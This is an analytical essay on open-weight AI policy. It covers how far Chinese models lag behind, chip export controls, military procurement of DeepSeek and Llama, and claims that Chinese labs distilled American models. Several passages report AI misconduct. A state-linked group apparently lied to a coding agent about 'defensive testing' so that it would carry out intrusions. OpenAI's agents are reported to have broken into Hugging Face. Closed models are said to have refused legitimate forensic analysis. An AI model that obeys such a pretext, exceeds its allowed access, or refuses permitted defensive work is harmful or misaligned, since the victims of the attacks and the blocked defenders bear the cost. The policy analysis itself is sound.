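Open models can also trail by only a short time and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models using an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models will take to reach Fable's level, which is what matters for premise 4.

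### How old capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains why capabilities can spread quickly without the largest developers losing their lead. Better chips and methods make it cheaper to train a model of any given quality, so more developers can afford one. The paper calls this the access effect. But the largest developers can use the same improvements to train better models than before, which the paper calls the performance effect.

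Suppose a leader can spend 10^26 FLOP on a training run, a follower can spend 10^25, and methods improve tenfold in a year. A year later the follower can match the leader's old model. The leader can now train a model that would have taken 10^27 FLOP with the old methods, so it is still a year ahead. If the leader has R times the follower's compute and methods improve g-fold a year, the lag in years is

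log R ÷ log g

A tenfold difference in compute produces a lag of 25 months if methods improve threefold a year, 12 months if they improve tenfold, and just under seven if they improve 60-fold. The measured lags of four to eight months would require methods to improve between 32-fold and 1,000-fold a year, which is faster than most researchers believe. Chinese developers must therefore also be catching up in other ways, such as adding chips or distilling American models, or else the benchmarks overstate how capable their models are.

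Open models extend access well beyond large companies. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance frontier models had reached a year or less earlier. Most capabilities will therefore spread eventually even if nobody publishes a frontier model's weights, and publishing them mainly makes this happen sooner.

### What remains of a one-year delay

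Suppose chip controls would keep a Chinese laboratory from matching a new American model for 12 months, but someone else publishes an equally good open-weight model after four. The laboratory gets the capability eight months early, and a third of the delay remains. If the open-weight model came after six months, half the delay would remain, and if it came after eight, two thirds would.

This calculation applies to China only if the open model comes from elsewhere. If a Chinese company trained the model under the chip controls, the controls delayed China by four months rather than 12, and publishing the model did not shorten that delay. It only gave the capability to other Chinese users and the rest of the world. A country that could not have trained such a model within a year gains the eight months whoever publishes it.

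The measured lags also limit how much an American release can weaken the controls. If China is four to eight months behind, an American company that publishes a frontier model on its first day gives China that model's capabilities four to eight months sooner. If the company waits eight months, China gains little or no time. Amazon's Ergo was further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so by Raschka's measure it offered China nothing new.

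### Whether a lag makes open release harmless

Some supporters of open release find the lag reassuring because, by the time anyone can download a capability, the leading companies and governments have something better and have had months to prepare. This argument is reasonable for a contest between two sides, where it matters who is ahead. UK AISI likewise describes the lag as preparation time for network defenders.

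Preparation time helps only if defenders finish in time. Commey treats this as a race. Selected defenders get the model first, and they must put protection in place before the public release and before adversaries obtain a substitute elsewhere. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance that the defenders win is

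μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's baseline of 0.95 for λ and treats the lag as the time before public release. The defenders' speeds are invented.

| Average time defenders need | 4-month lag | 8-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 6 months | 42% | 58% | 64% |
| 2 years | 13% | 21% | 26% |

A four-month lag helps defenders nearly as much as a year-long one if they only need to install an update, but even a year is usually too short if they have to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations.

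A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber skills, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it could use security fixes that users had not yet received to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

For some dangers, the gap between open models and the frontier hardly matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores do not show that a model could help someone make a weapon. But if an open model ever enabled untrained people to cause a deadly epidemic, the existence of a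 better model elsewhere would not protect anyone. Even a lag of several years would be too short unless vaccines, screening or other defences were ready by the end of it, because nobody could withdraw the weights after release.

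## What a rival state gains from a model it could not train

Suppose an intelligence service uses a language model to look for flaws in other countries' software. With the best model it already has, it finds 20 useful flaws a month. Then an American company publishes a better model, and the service finds 30. (The figures are invented.) The service gains ten flaws a month from the release, because it would have found the other 20 anyway. The gain lasts only until the service gets another model just as good. If that takes six months, the total gain is 60 flaws.

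The strategic value of a release to a state is the difference between what the state can do with the model and what it could have done by the same date without it. This difference depends on how much better the model is than the state's alternative and on how long the state would otherwise have waited for an equally good one (premise 4 of the argument). Premise 5 was that the difference matters to armed forces, intelligence services or economies.

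### Commey's model of substitutes

In Commey's formula, a rival's expected gain t years after a release is q × e^(−λt), where q is the model's worth to the rival and λ is the yearly rate at which the rival finds substitutes. For the intelligence service, q is ten flaws a month. At Commey's rate for sophisticated adversaries, the expected gain falls from ten flaws a month at release to 3.9 a month after one year. The total over all future months is 126 flaws, which is ten flaws a month multiplied by the average wait for a substitute, 12.6 months.

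The same formula applies to everyone else who can download the model:

| Group | λ per year | Average wait for a substitute | Share of q left after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 12.6 months | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 50% |
| Opportunists | Near zero | Very long | Nearly all |

Opportunists are people who would misuse a model if it were free and easy to get but would not steal or train one. Release adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries after a year, unless the model is at least 1.28 times as useful to the adversaries as to defenders. In Commey's baseline the ratio is 1.16, so defenders gain slightly more.

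These rates are only illustrative. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, starting with the time a sophisticated adversary needs to obtain a substitute. The lags in the previous section suggest a higher λ for China. An average wait of four to eight months would mean a λ of 3 to 1.5 per year, which leaves 5% to 22% of the gain after a year. But those lags are based on benchmark scores, and a model that matches another at finding flaws may still be worse at breaking into a network.

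A constant rate is also unrealistic because it implies that a laboratory two months from finishing its own model has the same chance of success next month as one that hasn't started.

The model is more useful for showing how the routes to a substitute combine. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that chip controls raise the average time a rival needs to train an equal model from one year to two, and that theft, distillation and foreign releases would together supply one in 18 months on average. With the controls, the combined rate is 0.5 + 0.67 per year, and the average wait is about ten months. Without them, the rate is 1 + 0.67, and the wait is about seven months. The controls double the training time but lengthen the wait by only three months because they affect only one route, whereas a release reduces the wait to zero.

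### ChatBIT and other military uses of Llama

The best-known example of a rival's army using American weights is ChatBIT, which Reuters reported in November 2024. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which are under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather intelligence and answer military questions. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), which carries the Reuters report, identifies the base model as Llama 2. However, the training details in Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) fit the first Llama, released in February 2023.

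The researchers used only 100,000 records of military dialogue. At the rate Stanford trained Alpaca, training on them would take around a hundred chip-hours. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the data "a drop in the ocean" and doubted it had added much capability.

Reuters reported the researchers' claim that ChatBIT outperformed models with about 90% of GPT-4's ability. According to Cheung, the model it beat was Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, and the 90% figure for Vicuna was itself only a claim. The tests were BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue will tend to use the vocabulary of military reference answers, whether or not it understands the subject better. In one of the examples the researchers showed, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US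 Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not.

Nobody outside the project seems to know whether the army ever used ChatBIT, and Reuters could not confirm what the model could do. The researchers didn't say whether it had been used, but they hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

Chinese defence companies also experimented with Llama 2. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which builds military aircraft, used it to plan how an aircraft should jam enemy radar. Llama chose the general settings, and a separate program, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusted them moment by moment. In a simulation, this raised the reward score by 25–31%. The score measures success under rules the researchers wrote, so it's hard to know how well the system would work against a real radar. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO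 proposed using the 70-billion-parameter version to control simulated troops in training exercises, but Cheung reports no test results. Police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, studied how Llama could summarise reports and sort incidents.

Cheung concludes that adaptations like these are improving China's defences. The published evidence doesn't support this, since none of the three military projects is known to have been deployed. Even if they worked, building them on a foreign model probably gained China little. When the ChatBIT researchers published their paper in June 2024, the larger Chinese model Yi-34B had been available for seven months.

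The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) reached much the same view of ChatBIT a few days after the Reuters report, noting that DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivalled Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The think tank was worried about later releases, because it expected the gap between American and Chinese models to widen as the chip controls took effect. Publishing a much stronger model, it argued, would then let China "leap-frog to the state of the art overnight". The gap has not widened as it expected, but the argument would still apply to any American model far ahead of the rest.

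### Meta's answer and its licence

Meta told Reuters that the army's use of its models was unauthorised, and that the role of a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. The second point is a version of the objection to premise 4. It was probably right about ChatBIT, but it would not justify releasing a model that China couldn't match.

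Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use, espionage and weapons development. But Meta could do little about a violation, because the researchers had the weights and could train and run the model on their own machines. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, points out that the licence restrained people who were willing to obey it, including the American military until November 2024, when Meta began allowing US government agencies to use Llama. DeepSeek publishes R1 under the MIT licence, which permits military use.

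### What the Chinese military asked for next

Most of the available evidence from after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 involves Chinese models rather than Llama. Much of it consists of procurement notices from military units. McFaul and Bresnick, two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected thousands of these notices and described some of them in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports others from the investigation by the two House committees.

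| Date of notice | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, which staff could adapt | Z.ai's GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | 16 H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek |
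| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

Other notices asked for DeepSeek models to command groups of drones and to produce propaganda.

A procurement notice shows that a unit wanted something and was allowed to request it, but not that anyone delivered a working system. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick accept that their documents cannot establish how far the military has adopted AI. Reuters could not find out whether any supplier had fulfilled the army's order for robot dogs that would scout in packs, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Recorded Future (2025), a security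 company that studied generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, also warns that developers and sellers of these tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

Some evidence of use is firmer. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, has sold the military and its suppliers tens of millions of renminbi worth of AI hardware, mostly built around Huawei's chips. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was already using DeepSeek in aeronautical research, but he gave no figures for how much it helped.

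Cheung and Lau counted only dozens of notices naming DeepSeek in six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices of every kind each day. They call adoption "nascent" and describe doubts within the military's institutes. Researchers at an artillery and air defence academy thought R1 was too large for small unmanned vehicles. They preferred V3, which they considered more compact, but found that it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so these evaluations also deserve some caution.

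### How American work still reaches the army

American open releases may also have played a part, although the models in the table are Chinese. The request of May 2025 names DeepSeek-70B, which is presumably DeepSeek's distilled version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If so, the military laboratory that made the request was asking for Meta's weights with Chinese post-training. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 140 gigabytes, so the 16 H100s could run several copies.

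McFaul and Bresnick argue more broadly that civilian progress reaches the Chinese military. As far as they know, China's best models come from its commercial laboratories rather than its government, and the military buys or downloads what those laboratories make. Chip controls that slow the laboratories should therefore slow the military too. By the same reasoning, an American release that helps a Chinese laboratory will eventually help the military, even if the military never downloads the American model itself.

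A rival can also benefit from American models whose weights are not public. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that military researchers had distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models to train defence systems.

Others have used closed models directly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations in 2025. The group falsely told the model that the work was defensive security testing, and the model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

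However, closed models are only a partial substitute for open weights. Anthropic noticed the campaign, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own servers. The notice of May 2026 also required a model that could run on an isolated military network, which a hosted American model cannot do. For that kind of work, the state would need to substitute another open-weight model or one it has trained itself.

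### Laboratories, chips or neither

Commey's λ can express Just Security's argument that smaller states may depend on open models more than China does. Suppose an American company publishes a model clearly better than every other open model. A state with strong laboratories, such as China, would need six months on average to produce an equal. A state with plenty of chips but no frontier laboratory would need two years, perhaps by hiring a foreign team or stealing a model. A sanctioned state with neither would need four years. All three waits are invented. The last column assumes that Chinese laboratories publish their models as soon as they finish them and that the other two states have no faster route.

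| State | Average wait if China keeps its models closed | Share of the gain left after one year | Share left if China publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong laboratories | 6 months | 14% | 14% |
| Chips but no laboratory | 2 years | 61% | 14% |
| Neither | 4 years | 78% | 14% |

As long as China publishes its best models, everyone else can get a substitute for an American model almost as soon as China can, so an American release gives all three states a similar head start. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing, the same release would become much more valuable to the other two states but no more valuable to China.

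These are shares of q, and q differs between states. The state with chips could gain the most, because it could not have trained the model itself but can run many copies in its civil service, industry and armed forces. It would also become less dependent on Washington. Without open weights, it must rent closed models from companies in one of the two countries that, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. That access can end without warning, as it did for users in allied countries in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights to such states as a hedge. The hedge is a benefit when the state is an ally, but if it is a rival, the United States loses the power to cut off its access.

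The sanctioned state can do less with the weights because it can run only a few copies of the model, or only a smaller model, and it may lack people who can adapt it. But a few copies are enough for hacking, and the state may have no other source of a model this good. In a similar example from Commey, adversaries need five years on average to find a substitute, while defenders need only eight months. A year after release, the adversaries still have 82% of the gain and the defenders 22%.

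### Whether an army can use a language model

The simplest objection to premise 5 is that language models have not yet made much difference to armed forces. Most of the documented uses are translation, paperwork, simulations and answering questions. A release can also lose much of its value before an army has learned to use it. More than a year passed between Meta's release of the first Llama and the ChatBIT paper. At Commey's baseline rate, a rival that needed 18 months to start using a downloaded model would have a 76% chance of already having a substitute by then.

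That delay is shorter for some tasks than for others. An intelligence service that searches software for flaws can switch to a better model in days, without redesigning drones or retraining troops. An army that has already built a system around DeepSeek can also replace the model faster than it built the system. So the Chinese military may now be able to exploit a release faster than the slow start of 2024 suggests.

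The size of the improvement also matters. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, release still adds slightly more to adversaries' capability (0.68) than to defenders' (0.61). A model that suddenly became very good at attacking networks might fit this description, although nobody has measured such a ratio.

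### Distrust of foreign models

An army might refuse to use a rival's model even if it is free. The Jerusalem Post reports that Chinese officials speak of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning reducing dependence on Western technology and keeping control of important digital systems. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick studied require domestic technology. Some Chinese analysts worry even about DeepSeek, because outsiders can inspect an open model and look for ways to manipulate it.

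Running the weights on an isolated network prevents the model from sending anything back to its developer. Someone could still have trained it to behave badly in certain situations, which is hard to detect by inspecting several hundred billion numbers. An army worried about this might use an American model for research but keep it out of weapons.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has similarly argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. But McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, so distrust evidently doesn't always stop the military from seeking a better foreign product. Distrust probably reduces the use of American weights more now than in 2024, because Chinese units can choose among several good domestic models.

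### What the releasing side gains

A release also strengthens the country it comes from. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Running the model on its own machines also kept the evidence from reaching an outside provider.

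The gains can be commercial too. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that free Chinese models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026 people had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. An American developer that releases no open-weight models leaves this advantage to its Chinese competitors. A community of users may keep growing, even while the rival's head start shrinks as it finds substitutes.

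Supporters of restriction can reply that the United States can use a model without publishing it. The developer can give the weights privately to the armed forces, allies and companies that run important networks. That would provide many of the security benefits, but it would leave out small organisations and volunteer programmers, who maintain much of the world's software, and it would not win users from Qwen.

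Commey works out what should decide the matter when a state rival already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then leaves the rival as capable as before, so its gain drops out of the comparison. Releasing the model with safeguards is better if

defenders' yearly gain + other yearly benefits − added yearly misuse > ρ × one-time loss

The one-time loss is the expected harm from being unable to recall the weights, and ρ is the annual discount rate. With Commey's illustrative ρ of 0.35, a one-time loss of 100 units justifies withholding the model unless its yearly benefits exceed the yearly harm from misuse by more than 35 units. For an American model no better than Kimi K3, the case for withholding would have to rest on harm done by people outside China's government, and most of them could download Kimi K3 instead.

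## Chinese open models trained under chip restrictions

Most of the open models that now compete with American ones come from companies the chip controls were meant to hold back. This challenges premise 1 of the argument, that the controls deny or delay advanced AI by withholding training compute. If Chinese laboratories can train such models despite the controls, then the controls have little effect for an American open release to undo.

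### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and described its training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, which took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months. The usual formula gives

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta used about 11.6 times as much compute, and as many chip-hours, for Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek therefore got roughly the same amount of work per chip-hour as Meta, and V3 was cheaper because it needed less computation.

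Most of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. But the design makes training harder because the experts sit on different chips. If the model keeps selecting the same few experts, their chips fall behind while the rest are idle. DeepSeek gave each expert a bias, a number the model adds to that expert's score when selecting experts. After every training step, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones.

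Data also has to travel between the chips, which is a particular problem on the H800 because its links are slow. DeepSeek wrote software that moves one batch of data while the chips calculate with another. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and which the chips can multiply faster.

The widely cited cost of about $5.6 million is the price of renting the chips for the final run. DeepSeek added 119,000 chip-hours for training the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, bringing the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, then multiplied that total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Bank of America called the claim "misleading" for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. If DeepSeek spent the same share of its R&D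 compute on final runs as the three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, the whole effort would have cost $25 million to $58 million. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would cost $61 million.

DeepSeek could have bought its H800 chips legally. Nvidia launched the H800 in March 2023 to comply with the American rules, according to TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU that powers DeepSeek's AI*, and BIS did not restrict it until that October. V3's training data runs to July 2024, so DeepSeek was still using H800s most of a year after legal sales stopped.

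R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 more to train R1. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost at $294,000, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour and excluding the cost of training V3. The open model did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. It beat o1 by 0.6 percentage points on AIME, but scored 30% on a test of factual questions where o1 scored 47%. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one version of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. American technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in value after the release.

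### Four explanations of DeepSeek's success

People drew very different conclusions from these facts, and each conclusion implied something about what would happen next.

The chip controls had failed. After more than two years under them, a Chinese company had nearly caught up with American laboratories. If chips mattered as little as this suggests, Chinese laboratories should soon have drawn level and stopped complaining about shortages.

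DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were still legal in 2023, before the controls took effect, so its success showed little about how a laboratory would do without them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) argued that the releases did not undermine the case for controls. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he estimated that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Reasoning models were so new that no company had spent much on training them, which created a "crossover point" where several companies could make good ones. He expected this to end soon as the leaders increased their spending, and thought the most important models of 2026 and 2027 would need millions of chips. On this view, the gap between American and Chinese models should have widened.

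**The controls encouraged efficiency.** Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up, because a shortage of chips pushed its engineers to use them more efficiently. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which was losing sales because of the controls, said something similar about Chinese chipmakers in May 2025. The controls "gave them the spirit", he told the Financial Times, and Chinese researchers would "use their own chips" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). If this explanation is right, Chinese models will need less and less compute, and Chinese chips will replace American ones.

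**One explanation is that the controls worked, but some restricted chips still got through.** Amodei also believed that DeepSeek had a mixture of chips that were not yet banned, chips that had arrived before a ban, and chips that were probably smuggled. Under this explanation, DeepSeek would have had more and better chips without the controls. Its founder's complaint about the chip embargo, which RAND cites, fits this explanation. If this is right, the best Chinese models should continue to depend on American chips, and their developers should continue to run short of them.

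### Which chips trained the newer models

In November 2025, more than two years after the US banned exports of H800s to China, a Moonshot executive said that the company had trained Kimi K2 Thinking on them, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips*. He added that American rivals had far more high-end chips. Zhang (2025) reports that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said a rumoured training cost of $4.6 million wasn't official and that no single figure could cover failed experiments.

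The chips used to train the models of 2026 are harder to identify, because people often confuse running a model on Chinese chips with training it on them. A model trained on American chips can still run on Chinese ones.

#### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion, according to NVIDIA. DeepSeek pretrained both on more than 32 trillion tokens. It estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best closed models.

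DeepSeek did not disclose which chips it had used for V4, and Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to AI Proem's *Part 2*. Quartz (2026) also says that nobody outside the companies knows how they divided the work between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. These more careful accounts don't support Fortune's (2026) report that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, or Tom's Hardware's conclusion that DeepSeek had avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely.

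eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it had adapted V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that its method of spreading experts across chips worked on both Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware. Neither statement means that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Ascend chips. An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters could not find out how the official got this information.

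The evidence that Huawei's chips can handle post-training is better. A group that includes Huawei says it post-trained all of V4-Pro's weights on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The group started from weights that DeepSeek had already pretrained, so this doesn't show that the same chips could have pretrained V4.

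#### GLM-5.2

Z.ai reportedly made the boldest claim, that it trained GLM-5.2 using only Ascend chips. If that is true, Chinese chips can train a model about six months behind the frontier, which seriously weakens premise 1. But the claim comes from Digital Today, a Korean news site, which took it from Decrypt, an outlet that mainly covers cryptocurrency. A technical account of how many chips Z.ai used, and for how long, would be much stronger evidence.

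There is less dispute about whether GLM-5.2 can run on Chinese hardware. FlagOS, an open-source software project, got it working on chips from four other Chinese makers, though this does not show how the model was trained.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. All the detailed accounts of its training involve Nvidia chips, though they differ on which ones. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot used a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, its investor and cloud provider, and Bloomberg's sources said they were H200s. Alibaba disputed the type of chip but not the deal, according to The Next Web.

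Tom's Hardware describes another report that Moonshot linked eight-chip Blackwell servers within and between data centres. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a Blackwell chip, and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House. The accounts could all be partly true if Moonshot used different chips at different stages.

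If Alibaba's chips were H200s, they probably did not enter China under an American licence, since hardly any licensed H200s had arrived by then. Smugglers could have brought them in, or Alibaba could have rented them abroad. Renting the Blackwell chips in Thailand may have been legal, since the rule on remote access did not come until November 2026.

The table shows how much compute the models needed and how long pretraining would have taken on the cluster DeepSeek used for V3. It leaves out post-training. The figures for Kimi K3 are based on an assumed 30 trillion tokens, the same number as for Kimi K2.5.

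| Model | Pretraining compute | Time on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 years |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 54 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 months |

DeepSeek could have pretrained V4-Pro on its old H800s in five months, without smuggled or Huawei chips. Moonshot would have had to wait ten months for Kimi K3, longer than the four-to-eight-month lag behind the frontier. With 20,000 H200s, Moonshot would have needed about four weeks.

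### Checking the predictions

Chinese companies are still short of chips, which weakens the claim that the controls had failed. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of announcing Kimi K3 because it had too many requests, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that a researcher at a large Chinese technology company said training a frontier model on Chinese chips was difficult or impossible. By this account, the chips are one or two generations behind Nvidia's, and buyers wait months for them.

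There is also no sign that the gap has widened rapidly, as Amodei predicted it would. He put it at seven to ten months in January 2025, and most 2026 measurements fall between three and eight, though the methods differ too much to show that it has shrunk. Supporters of the controls can reply that his prediction has not had a proper test, because the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales in summer 2025 and Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad for most of 2026.

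Chinese developers have become more efficient. V4-Pro took about a quarter as much pretraining compute as Llama 3.1 405B, a much weaker model 21 months older. Moonshot claims that architectural changes made Kimi K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. According to Tom's Hardware, Bank of America analysts saw K3 as evidence that large-scale pretraining and better architecture can still bring big improvements despite the compute shortage.

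It is less clear that the controls caused these efficiency gains. They may well have prompted DeepSeek's software for hiding slow communication between chips, since Nvidia had slowed that communication in the H800 to satisfy the rules. But Google researchers were using mixtures of experts in 2021, before the controls existed, and every company that pays for chips has a reason to use fewer. By most estimates, the compute needed for a given capability has been falling at least threefold a year, so a 2.5-fold gain from architecture in the year between Moonshot's K2 and K3 is not unusual. Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them on larger clusters.

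Huang's prediction that Chinese researchers would use their own chips has come true for running models, but not clearly for pretraining them.

The evidence best supports the view that the chip export controls are leaky. DeepSeek used chips from before a ban, and Moonshot apparently used newer ones that it could not have bought freely. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot also runs its models on Nvidia's H20s. The companies that made the best Chinese models needed American hardware and didn't have enough of it.

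This supports a modest version of premise 1, in which the controls cause some delay. The length of that delay is unknown, because nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have done with unlimited chips. The lag doesn't measure it, since without controls they might have led the world or might have trailed by several months anyway.

### The distillation accusations

Chinese laboratories may also have kept up by training on the answers of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on an industrial scale. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, reports that by Anthropic's count the three companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million of them. Its exchanges targeted coding, data analysis, reasoning and the use of tools and computers,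 according to Hamit (2026) in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*.

Kratsios made the White House's accusation about Fable and Kimi K3 on 22 July. He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Neither published any evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers criticised the accusation for this reason.

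Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. This suggests that the training data contained Claude's answers, but doesn't show how they got there. DeepSeek found that V3's pretraining data included many web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, and says it did not add them on purpose. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could also have collected Claude's answers from the web by accident.

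Moonshot had denied the rumours a day before Kratsios's post. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with companies, credited three of its own techniques, UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* reports:

- **A better optimiser**, the part of the training program that decides how much to change each weight. Huang said it gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as older methods get out of 40 trillion, which halves the cost.
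- **Linear attention.** With ordinary attention, a passage ten times as long takes about 100 times as many comparisons between tokens. Huang said that with Moonshot's version, training on a passage ten times as long costs only ten times as much.
- **Attention residuals**, which change how information passes between layers. He said they keep the training of such a large model stable and make inference 25% more efficient.

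These are the company's own figures. They do not rule out distillation, since a lab can improve its architecture and still train on the outputs of another company's model.

### What two weeks with Fable could explain

The main objection to the White House's account is timing. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, told TechCrunch that Fable had been public only since 1 July, about two weeks before Moonshot announced K3. He thought this was too little time to generate the data, train a model and release it. According to Dir.bg's *Разследване*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI was also sceptical. He argued that distillation matters less than it used to, because the best models now need complex reinforcement learning, which takes enormous computing power. According to National Business Daily, even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release of K3, accepted that distillation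 could not explain its performance.

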